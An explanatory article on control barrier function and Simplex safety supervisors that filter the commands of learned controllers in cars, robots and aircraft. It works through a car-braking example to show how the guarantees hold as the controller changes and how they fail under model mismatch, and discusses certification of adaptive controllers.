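# Control barrier function supervisors for learning controllers, and the certification of controllers that adapt

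## What is a safety supervisor, and why would a learning controller need one?

A safety supervisor is a component that sits between a machine's controller and its actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that move it). It checks each command and alters any that would lead to danger. Engineers also call it a safety filter or a run-time assurance system, and have built such supervisors for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. The supervised controller may be a human pilot, a conventional program, or a neural network whose behaviour comes from training and may keep changing after the machine enters service. Many recent supervisors use a control barrier function, a function of the machine's state that defines which commands are safe.

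### A car and a stopped obstacle

A car is driving straight towards a stopped lorry. The two numbers that describe the situation, the car's distance to the lorry and its speed, are called the state. The controller sends the actuators a command, here an acceleration or a braking force. The plant is the physical system under control together with its environment, which here includes the car, its tyres, the road and the lorry. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command from it, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the new state. This loop, which runs many times a second, is called feedback.

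Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v, or 25 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h). At that speed, it can still stop in time if it is 26 metres from the lorry. At 24 metres it has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these cases with two sets. The constraint set holds every state in which nothing bad has happened yet. The safe set is smaller and holds only the states from which the system can stay out of danger from then on. For the car, at distance d from the lorry, the safe set is every state in which d − v²/16 is zero or more. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and a supervisor's job is to make the safe set forward invariant.

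A dangerous command may therefore look harmless when the controller issues it. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the lorry, moving at 20 m/s, and the controller commands a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car is then just under 24 metres from the lorry, moving at 20.2 m/s, and needs 25.5 metres to stop. Full braking over the same tenth of a second would have kept the spare metre. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give a steering example in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, where a wrong angle held for a fraction of a second doesn't take a car off the road at once but can make going off the road unavoidable.

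So a supervisor has to judge a command by its consequences, and it needs equations for the plant to predict them. The car's equations contain one physical fact, the braking limit of 8 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, and a supervisor that still uses 8 will pass commands that end in a crash. This difference between the plant and the supervisor's equations is called model mismatch. Hobbs and colleagues write that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

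### Learned controllers, and three ways in which they change

A learned controller is a function from states to commands whose parameters are set by training on data rather than by an engineer's derivation. Its output before the supervisor checks it is the nominal command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of training such a controller. In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, in a simulator or on the real machine. In imitation learning, it copies an expert's decisions. Deep reinforcement learning can handle complicated, high-dimensional systems whose motion isn't smooth, such as those that make and break contact with the ground. But according to the review's comparison of methods, reinforcement learning without a model of the plant has no intrinsic guarantee about how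 the controller and plant will behave together.

Training prepares a controller for conditions that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or designed for and those it meets in use, and physical machines encounter it constantly. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) lists wind, motor wear and modelling error among the things that make a robot's motion depart from prediction. A driving controller trained on dry roads with new tyres will eventually have to drive in rain on worn tyres, and an engineer can learn very little about what it will do then by inspecting the network's parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the complete system fails safely under distribution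 shift.

One response is to let the controller change along with the plant. If the car slows less than the controller commanded, the controller can measure the shortfall and brake earlier next time. The idea has a long history in flight control. "A controller that changes after deployment" can mean at least three things, though, and it pays to keep them apart:

- An adaptive controller adjusts some of its own parameters within seconds, in response to measurements. Its designers fix the form of the controller and the rule for adjusting it, and only the values move.
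- A system can update a learned model while it operates, from data that it has gathered over minutes or months. The model may describe the plant, or it may be the network that outputs the commands. Schoellig and colleagues call this online learning, as against offline learning, where data collection and training normally end before the controller goes to work.
- Engineers can retrain a model on their own computers, test the result, and install it through a software update. Between updates each machine runs a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change.

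In-service learning here means any change a system makes to its own learned parameters after deployment. This includes updating a model during operation, and adjusting parameters within seconds if those parameters are learned. It doesn't include retraining by engineers, because people make that change and can examine the new model before any machine uses it.

### Why certification and change fit badly together

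Certification is an authority's finding, based on evidence, that a design meets its safety requirements. Usually, the applicant states the requirements and collects evidence (analyses, test results and development records) for one exact configuration of hardware and software, and the authority approves that configuration. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues note, applicants must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. The authority demands more rigour for components whose failure could cause more harm, and the degree of rigour it demands is called the component's assurance level. The aviation software standard DO-178B, for example, had Level A for the most critical software and lower levels for less critical software.

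Test results apply to the parameters a controller had during the tests. If those parameters change after approval, the controller computes a different function from states to commands, and the results no longer describe the controller in use. After a software update, the applicant can repeat the tests on the new fixed version, at added expense. A controller that learns in service, however, may start using new parameters in flight or on the road before anyone has examined them. The applicant could try to prove in advance that every controller the learning process might produce is safe, but this is very hard for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues say that the complexity and changeability of learned systems often rule out rigorous guarantees even for the current controller.

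A supervisor can avoid this difficulty. If a small, fixed component can keep the plant inside the safe set whatever the nominal command, the safety argument can rest on that component. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers then need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. They also caution that run-time assurance provides extra confidence but does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, already describes an architecture of this kind.

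### The Simplex architecture

The architecture grew out of a problem with software upgrades, well before anyone wanted to use neural networks to fly aircraft. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues worked on systems whose owners were afraid to change them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had shown on a pilot plant that a modest process change improved both yield and quality. Management never adopted the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

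The standard protection against failure was to run the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output. This did not make upgrades easier. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program contains a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. Their solution was to let the computers run different controllers and to judge each one by its effect on the plant.

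The result was the Simplex architecture, which usually has three main parts. An untrusted controller does the everyday work and can be as complex as its designers like. A trusted fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the plant and switches between the two controllers. It lets the untrusted controller's commands through as long as the fallback could still recover from where the plant is heading, and switches to the fallback just before that stops being true. In the car, the fallback would be full braking and the monitor would compute d − v²/16.

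The scheme is practicable because the monitor doesn't have to work out whether a command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's output is correct, but that it is often possible to tell whether the resulting state will still lie within the margin of stability. The monitor rejects commands that might take the plant outside that margin and allows the rest. Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is elaborate and new, its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the much older 747, and the aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

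Sha and colleagues also built a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. They give no counts of trials or failures, so this was more a demonstration than an experiment. Still, it tested the architecture against arbitrary faults in the controller, and to the supervisor a badly trained network is another such fault. Sha (2008) also counts people as unverifiable components, giving the example of a hospital patient who operates a morphine pump.

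However, the pendulum stayed the same throughout. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex may not work correctly after a physical failure, because the failure can change the plant's dynamics and the original design may not suit the damaged system. This is a problem for putting an adaptive controller under a Simplex supervisor, because a changed plant is one of the main reasons to adapt and also the condition in which the fixed fallback and monitor are least reliable.

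Later researchers have relaxed other parts of the design. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation, which allows even the fallback to be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands. Zheng and colleagues still propose the basic Simplex layout as the runtime layer for systems that contain large language and vision models.

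### Switching to a fallback, or correcting the command

A Simplex supervisor sends on either the nominal command or the fallback's command, never a blend of the two. The designer has to decide when to return control to the untrusted controller after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues observe in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the traditional design never returns it. Their version does, and it retrains the neural controller online so that the controller becomes safer with use. Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system that rolls an F-16 level and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground, keeps control until the aircraft is on a clear course.

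If the supervisor returns control too readily, the untrusted controller may push the plant straight back to the boundary, so that the supervisor keeps switching between it and the fallback. Wabersich and colleagues show this in a simulation of an inverted pendulum. The nominal command is deliberately unsafe, applying full torque in one direction for two seconds, in the other for two, and then in the first again. Their switching supervisor, which applies the fallback for a hundredth of a second at a time, keeps the pendulum within its limits, but the torque chatters violently near the edge of the safe set. The safe set also covers only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds. This is more because of their simple fallback than because of switching itself, and a better fallback would enlarge the set. Chattering is harder to eliminate. It wears out actuators, and a passenger would notice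 if a car's supervisor only ever intervened by braking fully.

The alternative is to correct the command. At every cycle the supervisor sends the command closest to the nominal one that still keeps the system safe. A car with such a supervisor would start to reduce the requested acceleration while the lorry was still a good way off, then brake progressively harder. Control barrier function supervisors work this way. The barrier function is zero or more on the safe set, and a limit on how fast it may fall determines which commands are allowed, so the correction grows as the system approaches the boundary. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), switching interferes least in principle, because it does nothing until the boundary, while correction gives smoother motion. Correction also takes more computation during operation, because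 the supervisor has to solve a small optimisation problem at each cycle.

Two other methods address the same problem. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes in advance, for every state, how far from failure the system can stay under the best possible control, and the safe command is the one that raises this value fastest. A predictive filter plans a short sequence of commands at every cycle, checks that the predicted motion respects the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, and sends the first command. Numerical reachability gets closest to the largest possible safe set, but it is practical only for systems with few state variables. When the plant's equations have a convenient form, a barrier function is easy to construct and takes very little computation to evaluate, but it is hard to find one that the real brakes and motors, with their limited strength, can enforce.

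## How does a control barrier function turn an unsafe command into a safe one?

A barrier function supervisor relies on two things that its designer supplies: equations for the plant, and a function h of the state that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. The equations usually take the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the command and a dot means "rate of change over time". The term f(x) is the plant's motion under a command of zero, and g(x)u is the effect of the command, which is proportional to u. For the car and the stopped lorry, with distance d, speed v and a commanded acceleration a (negative for braking), the equations are ḋ = −v and v̇ = a.

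### From the edge of the safe set to its interior

In 1942 the mathematician Nagumo found the exact condition for a set to be forward invariant. Only the edge matters, where h = 0. If ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the edge, no trajectory can cross it. If h is falling at some point of the edge, a trajectory that starts there leaves the set. (The theorem needs an h that isn't flat at the edge, because a flat h has ḣ = 0 whichever way the state moves.)

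A supervisor could use this result directly by doing nothing until h reached zero and then picking a command that stops h from falling. This is the switching design, which causes chattering. The first control barrier functions, which Wieland and Allgöwer proposed in 2007, in effect required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. A car under that rule could never reduce its spare distance, so it would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the lorry.

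Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the rule in a 2014 conference paper on adaptive cruise control, using a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, which a journal published in 2017, added the version that is now standard, in which h simply falls to zero at the edge:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

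α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a constant times h, so from here on α denotes that constant, in units of "per second", and the condition is ḣ ≥ −αh. Under this condition, h can fall quickly far inside the set, where it is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge itself.

This condition keeps the system safe because at the edge, where h = 0, it becomes ḣ ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. It also limits how fast h can fall before then. If h fell at exactly the rate αh, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it, and the condition keeps h on or above that curve. With α = 1 and 10 metres to spare, the car must still have at least 3.7 metres after one second and half a metre after three. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as the car nears the edge, so the supervisor acts before the car gets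 there.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) show in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the theory, that if some controller makes a closed and bounded set forward invariant, then the function h describing that set satisfies the barrier condition for some α (again provided that h isn't flat at the edge). The condition therefore doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could keep safe, though a particular α can still be too cautious.

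According to the overview, the condition also brings back a system that noise has pushed out of the set, because h is negative there and the condition requires it to rise. This only works if the actuators are strong enough outside the set. The car's are not, because once it is too close to stop, no braking it can manage will restore the spare distance.

### The closest safe command

How fast h changes depends on the command. By the chain rule,

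ḣ = L_f h + (L_g h)u

where L_f h is the rate of change of h under a zero command and L_g h is the additional change per unit of command. Both are numbers (or, for a command with several parts, a number and a row of numbers) that the supervisor can compute once it has measured the state. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, and the commands that satisfy it fill everything on one side of a flat plane.

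The supervisor picks the command on the permitted side that is closest to the nominal command:

minimise ½|u − u_nom|² subject to L_f h + (L_g h)u ≥ −αh

Optimisers call this a quadratic program, since it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. With one constraint and no actuator limits it needs no numerical solver. Let s be the shortfall, the amount by which the nominal command misses the condition:

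s = max(0, −αh − L_f h − (L_g h)u_nom)

The answer is

u = u_nom + s(L_g h)ᵀ / |L_g h|²

If the nominal command is safe, s is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the supervisor moves it to the nearest point on the plane. Designers add actuator limits as further linear constraints and use a solver to find the command. Ames and colleagues report that programs of this kind have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

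For the car, let b be the strongest braking it can manage. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so take the spare distance as the barrier:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Differentiating gives ḣ = −v − (v/b)a. The barrier condition becomes −v − (v/b)a ≥ −αh, and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 10 metres, and the limit on acceleration is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the learned controller commands +1, the supervisor sends −2.5 instead. The general formula gives the same result. The command would make h fall at 24 m/s where the condition permits 10, a shortfall of 14. Since L_g h is −4, the correction is 14 × (−4)/16 = −3.5, which reduces +1 to −2.5. If the controller had commanded −3, the supervisor would have passed it through unchanged. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches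 −5, which is full braking.

Nothing in the inequality refers to how the nominal controller works. Its command appears only as the point from which the supervisor measures distance.

When a command combines a steering angle with a braking force, which safe command is closest to the requested one depends on the units, so the designer has to decide how many newtons of braking count as much as a degree of steering. The program also minimizes only the present correction, which can lead to more corrections in total. Wabersich and colleagues compare their filters on the inverted pendulum with an ideal one that is given every future request. The nominal controller misbehaves for six seconds. The ideal filter overrides it for about the first two and then stops intervening, because it has already moved the pendulum to a state where the remaining requests do no harm.

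A supervised robot can also get stuck. When a long wall stands between the robot and its goal, and the nominal command heads straight for the goal, the supervisor removes the part of the command that points into the wall. The robot slides along the wall to the spot nearest the goal and stays there, safe but unable to reach the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) treats this problem in general. "Asymptotically stable" in the title means that the system settles back into the same wrong place after a small push.

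### How α changes the intervention

With perfect equations and continuous control, every positive α prevents the car from hitting the lorry. The choice of α affects when the supervisor steps in and how abruptly. Suppose the controller commands a steady 20 m/s. The supervisor begins to override it when the limit drops to zero, at h = v/α. Braking then builds up at an initial rate of bα.

| α (per second) | Distance at which braking begins (m) | Limit on acceleration at 50 m and 20 m/s (m/s²) | Initial build-up of braking (m/s² per second) |
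|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | −3.75 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 60 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 45 | +5 | 20 |

With α = 1, the car takes about two seconds to reach a braking of 4 m/s². With α = 4, it takes about 0.4 seconds, which is abrupt enough for passengers to notice. As α grows, the supervisor behaves more like a switch at the 40-metre mark. A small α can make the supervisor intervene too early. At α = 0.5, it overrides the controller at twice the stopping distance, where there may be good reasons to keep going, such as a planned lane change.

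A large α also leaves less room for error. At α = 4 the car is still at full speed with 5 metres to spare, so a quarter-second braking delay would use up all 5. The theorem does not account for such delays or for errors in the model, because it assumes that commands act at once and that the equations are right.

### Barriers that the brakes can enforce

The function h is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can deliver at least one command that satisfies the condition. The spare distance meets this requirement. Under full braking, a = −b, so ḣ = −v + v = 0, which is at least −αh whenever h is zero or more. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, so the program always has a solution.

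Other sensible-looking barriers fail this test. Ames, Xu and colleagues begin their cruise control example with the driving-school rule of keeping a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel, or h = d − 1.8v. In simulation, their car approaches a slower one and keeps the gap, but it exceeds typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking because nothing in the program bounds the force. Once they limit braking to a quarter of gravity, the 1.8-second barrier is no longer enough. A car at 20 m/s then needs about 82 metres to stop, but the rule allows it to be 36 metres behind a stationary vehicle. They replace the rule with a barrier that calculates how much of the gap the car would lose if both vehicles braked as hard as they could. The new supervisor starts braking earlier and respects both the gap and the force limit. For a stationary vehicle ahead and no required time gap, their simpler formula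 reduces to d − v²/(2b).

The same idea applies to lane keeping. The car may drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane, and its sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.3 g, so the barrier function takes the distance left before the 0.9-metre limit and subtracts the distance the car needs to stop drifting.

The distance itself, h = d, does not work as a barrier, although it is the most obvious choice because a negative distance means a crash. Its rate of change is ḣ = −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The condition becomes v ≤ αd, and the supervisor's command cannot change whether that is true at the current state. While it is true, every command passes, including full throttle, and when it becomes false, no command satisfies it. Acceleration affects distance only through speed, so one has to differentiate the distance twice before the command appears. Control engineers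 say that the distance has relative degree two and that the spare distance has relative degree one.

High-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition in layers. Define a second function s = ḣ + k₁h, where k₁ is a positive constant. If s stays at zero or above, then ḣ ≥ −k₁h, and so h stays at zero or above too. The supervisor therefore enforces the barrier condition on s, that is, ṡ ≥ −k₂s. For the car, s = k₁d − v, which does respond to the acceleration, and the condition works out as

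a ≤ k₁k₂d − (k₁ + k₂)v

Both functions must be non-negative at the start, so the car can't begin faster than k₁d. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a version for any number of layers, the exponential control barrier function, in which the designer chooses the constants using standard linear control methods. Their example is a simulation of the two-legged robot DURUS walking over stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. The requirement that the foot land on the stone applies only at one future moment, so they replace it with two that apply throughout the step. The foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, and any path between the circles ends on the stone. Foot positions have relative degree two, like the car's distance.

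The layered barrier doesn't account for the strength of the actuators, so it can fail to prevent a crash. Set k₁ = k₂ = 1 per second for the car at 20 m/s. The formula first overrides a request for constant speed when the car is 40 metres from the lorry. The car needs all 40 metres to stop, even under full braking from that instant, but the formula starts with gentle braking. One second later it requires 7.4 m/s², the brakes can deliver only 5, and the car hits the lorry. Reducing both constants to 0.65 lowers the peak to 4.8 m/s², with braking from 62 metres. At 30 m/s the same constants produce a peak of 7.2 m/s². The designer therefore has to tune them for the highest speed and accept early braking at every lower one. The spare-distance barrier brakes at the right distance for each speed without this tuning, because b is part of it. Ames, Xu and colleagues warn that their construction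 for high relative degree may not be valid once commands are limited, and they leave the general case open.

### Several constraints at once

Real machines have more than one hazard to avoid. Each hazard has its own barrier function, which adds an inequality, and a single command must satisfy all the inequalities at once. Suppose the barrier for a lorry ahead requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while the barrier for a van close behind permits at most 2 m/s². Each barrier may be valid on its own, but no acceleration satisfies both. The program is then infeasible, so it returns no command when the supervisor needs to intervene.

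A common way to keep such programs solvable is to soften a constraint, which lets the solver violate it with a penalty. Ames, Xu and colleagues soften the performance constraint in their cruise controller. It treats the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal and the safe gap as a hard limit, so the car drives below the chosen speed whenever the two conflict. Softening a safety constraint also keeps the program solvable, but safety is no longer guaranteed while the constraint is violated.

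The cleaner solution is to require in advance that the constraints be compatible. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe set by several functions and counts them as a barrier only if, at each state in the set, one command satisfies all the inequalities together. The program then always has a solution. In the example, a joint barrier would have made the car slow down earlier, before the constraints for the lorry and the van could conflict. This makes the design harder, because the designer can no longer treat the hazards one by one. Ames, Xu and colleagues left the combination of cruise control and lane keeping for future work. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues reports a numerical method for the combination, and an experiment in which a small wheeled robot kept to its lane while following another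 robot.

### Between one sample and the next

The theory so far applies to a supervisor that adjusts the command continuously. A digital supervisor measures the state, computes a command and holds it until the next measurement. If the car at 50 metres holds −2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, its spare distance drops from 10 metres to 9.01, whereas the continuous condition guarantees at least 9.05. That four-centimetre difference is negligible, but the error can be dangerous when α is larger and the spare distance is smaller. If α is 20 per second and the spare distance is 1 metre, the limit on acceleration is zero, so the supervisor lets the car hold 20 m/s for the next tenth of a second. The car covers 2 metres, and at the next measurement it is a metre past the last point at which it could have stopped in time, even though every command satisfied the barrier condition when the supervisor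 computed it.

A discrete-time barrier function puts the condition on the next sample instead of on the rate of change:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1

In discrete time, the spare distance may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it can't go negative at any sample. The next state generally depends on the command in a more complicated way than ḣ does, so the optimisation may no longer be a quadratic program and may take much longer to solve. The guarantee also applies only at the samples. A fast robot could clip the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions, and Hsu and colleagues caution that designers who use discrete-time models must also ensure safety between steps. Wabersich and colleagues note that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. This makes sense because a system that moves in jumps can leave the set without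 ever being on its edge. Sampled-data methods keep the continuous equations and add a margin for the worst that can happen while the command is held constant.

Prediction over one control period is also useful in a Simplex supervisor, which needs an exact rule for when to switch to the fallback. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives this rule automatically. A barrier function first proves that the fallback is safe. A Taylor expansion then estimates the function's future value from its current value and derivatives, and the supervisor switches when the untrusted controller could otherwise take the plant out of the safe set. The tests used simulated microgrids (small local power networks) under neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the switch came only a few control periods before a violation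 would have occurred, so the neural controller stayed in control for nearly as long as it safely could. The rule also kept the grid safe when the researchers attacked the neural controller.

### Barriers from a fallback manoeuvre

For the car, one can write down h because everybody knows how to compute a stopping distance. For a drone or a robot arm there may be no such formula, but there is often an obvious thing to do in an emergency, such as braking to a hover. Backup barrier functions start from that manoeuvre. Let ρ(x) measure how far the state is from immediate danger. The supervisor asks what would happen if it started the fallback manoeuvre now, and takes the worst moment along the way:

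h(x) = the smallest value of ρ during the manoeuvre that starts from x

In the car example, ρ is the distance to the lorry and the manoeuvre is full braking. The distance is smallest once the car has stopped, when it equals d − v²/(2b). The general recipe therefore gives the same formula as before.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues give conditions under which this h is a valid control barrier function. While h is zero or more, the fallback command satisfies the barrier condition, so the program always has a solution. This remains true with actuator limits, provided that the manoeuvre respects them. A Simplex supervisor could use the same fallback, but it would have to perform the manoeuvre at the boundary. A backup barrier function supervisor only has to keep the manoeuvre available, so it can follow the learned controller for hours, adjusting the commands slightly when the manoeuvre would only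 just keep the system safe.

When no formula exists, the supervisor simulates the manoeuvre at every cycle. Because the simulation is finite, the designer also picks a small set of states where the fallback is known to stay safe for ever, such as a car at rest, and requires the simulated path to end there. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that, under mild assumptions, a barrier of this kind always has relative degree one, so it doesn't need layers. They also compare the resulting safe sets with the largest possible ones, and with a good fallback the two are close in many practical problems.

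A poor fallback makes the supervisor too cautious. If the only manoeuvre is braking in a straight line, the supervisor will classify a car 38 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s as unable to avoid a collision, although it might still swerve into an empty lane. The simulation also takes computing time. The program needs the gradient of h, so the supervisor has to work out how the whole simulated path would shift if the current state were slightly different, and this takes longer as the number of state variables grows. Because h is the smallest of many values along the path, it has no gradient where the worst moment jumps from one time to another. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation. Recent work extends the method to states that the supervisor can only estimate, as in *Output Feedback Backup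 Control Barrier Functions* (2026), and to plants with uncertain parameters, as in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

### Finding a barrier and checking it

Evaluating a barrier function takes microseconds. Most of the difficulty is in finding one and proving that it is valid. The proof has to show that a suitable command exists at each of the infinitely many states in the safe set.

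Sometimes algebra is enough to show that a suitable command always exists. If the actuators had unlimited strength, one would exist wherever L_g h is not zero, leaving only the states where the command has no effect on h to check. Wabersich and colleagues do this for their pendulum, using an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity as the safe set. These states lie on a single line through the upright position, and a short calculation shows that the condition holds there for any α up to 2 per second. They use 0.2 and choose the size of the ellipse with the torque limit in mind. The resulting supervisor removes the chattering of their switching design, but its safe set is noticeably smaller than the one they compute by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

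For plants whose equations are polynomials, a computer can search for both the barrier and the proof. The method relies on the fact that a sum of squares, such as (x − y)² + (2y)², can't be negative. The designer writes h as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for values that make the barrier condition a sum of squares. If it finds them, the inequality holds at every state. Some of the unknowns multiply one another, which solvers can't handle directly. The usual workaround, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain, is to fix some of the unknowns, solve for the others, then swap and repeat. The procedure may yield a small safe set, or find nothing even though a valid barrier exists.

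Both this search and reachability require much more computation as the number of state variables grows. The pendulum has two, and Wabersich and colleagues cover its states with a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. A drone has twelve: three for position, three for orientation, and their rates of change. A grid with 100 points per variable would have 10²⁴ points. The number of coefficients in a polynomial grows more slowly, but a general polynomial of degree four has 15 in two variables and 1,820 in twelve, and a good barrier may need a higher degree. Testing h at a million random states takes little computation and often exposes a bad candidate, but it can't rule out a failure at an untested state.

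Designers work around this by accepting tradeoffs. Some compute the barrier for a simplified model, such as a walking robot reduced to a moving point, and rely on a lower-level controller to make the real machine follow it. Others train a neural network to represent h, which they then have to verify. Backup barriers avoid the search but need a good fallback and more onboard computing power. Wabersich and colleagues conclude that there is still no well-established method for finding barrier functions under actuator limits.

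## Does the safety guarantee survive when the learned controller changes?

Finding a valid barrier function is hard, but the designer doesn't need a new one when the learned controller changes. For the car, the proof assumes only one thing about the command, which is that the acceleration the supervisor sends always satisfies a ≤ b(αh/v − 1). If engineers retrain the controller, or it rewrites its own parameters on the road, its nominal command will change and the supervisor may have to correct it more often. But the command that reaches the brakes will still satisfy the inequality, even if the controller produces random numbers, so h still can't fall below h(0)e^(−αt).

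*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adds one technical condition to the theorem: the controller must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its command can't change infinitely steeply as the state changes. Standard neural networks have this property. If a controller changes its parameters occasionally, the theorem applies to each period between updates, and each period starts inside the safe set because the previous one ended there.

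An applicant could put this argument to a certification authority. The authority would then want to examine everything else in the proof.

### What the proof takes for granted

The inequality keeps the car safe only if several other things are true:

- The supervisor's equations match the plant. For the car, b has to be the braking that the car will really get.
- The state estimates are accurate. If the car is moving at 20 m/s but the speed sensor reads 19, the supervisor computes a stopping distance of 36.1 metres instead of 40, and h comes out 3.9 metres too high.
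- The actuators do what the supervisor commands. A leaking brake line breaks the proof even if the equations were right when the car left the factory.
- The supervisor computes its command in time.
- At least one available command satisfies all the constraints at once.
- The safe set captures the real hazard. The car's h measures the spare distance to the lorry, so a pedestrian who steps out in front of the lorry doesn't appear in it, and the car can hit her while h is positive.

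These conditions can be hard to satisfy on real machines. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) identifies noisy state estimates as an obstacle to running a supervisor on a humanoid robot.

Retraining the learned controller leaves the proof intact, because the controller isn't on the proof's list of assumptions, but it can change how often the machine's safety depends on the proof. A controller that habitually leaves 30 metres to spare will rarely reveal that b is wrong by a tenth, while one that drives up to the edge of the safe set on every trip needs b to be right every time.

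### The controller, the plant and the supervisor's model

Three parts of a supervised system can change: the learned controller, the plant, and the supervisor's model of the plant. The argument above covers only changes to the controller.

Suppose rain changes the plant when the car is 50 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. The brakes now deliver only 70% of what the supervisor commands, so full braking is 3.5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 3.5) = 57.1 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable. The supervisor still computes a stopping distance of 40 metres and h = +10, so it commands only 2.5 m/s², and the car gets 1.75 m/s².

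If the learned controller keeps commanding a steady speed, the supervisor brakes harder as its computed h shrinks. After about 1.2 seconds h reaches zero, with the car 28 metres from the lorry and still moving at 16.8 m/s. From then on the supervisor commands full braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s (33 km/h).

A car that approaches from farther away does no better. If it holds a steady 20 m/s, the supervisor first intervenes at 60 metres, where the car actually has 2.9 metres to spare. The supervisor brakes gently at first, as it would on a dry road, and that margin is gone in less than a fifth of a second.

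The proof breaks at the edge of the safe set. With good brakes, full braking at h = 0 holds h steady. On the wet road at 20 m/s, the same command gives

ḣ = −20 + (20/5) × 3.5 = −6 m/s

so h keeps falling whatever the supervisor does. The set that the designer proved to be safe is no longer a set that the brakes can keep the car in.

An adaptive controller might do better here than its supervisor. Suppose the controller has measured how weak the brakes are and commands full braking at 60 metres. The supervisor allows the command, because the inequality only rules out braking too little, and the car stops with 2.9 metres to spare. However, the car's safety then depended on the controller, and nobody has proved that the controller will always keep the car safe.

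The safety proof can stop applying when the supervisor updates its own model, even if the update is correct. Suppose that at 50 metres the supervisor works out the true braking limit and changes b from 5 to 3.5. This immediately lowers h from +10 to −7.1, but the proof requires h to be at least zero at the start. If a faulty estimate instead raised b to 8 on a dry road, the supervisor would compute h = +25 and let the car accelerate at 2 m/s² when it should already be braking. Designers can add margins for model error or restrict how the model may change, but these methods need their own proofs.

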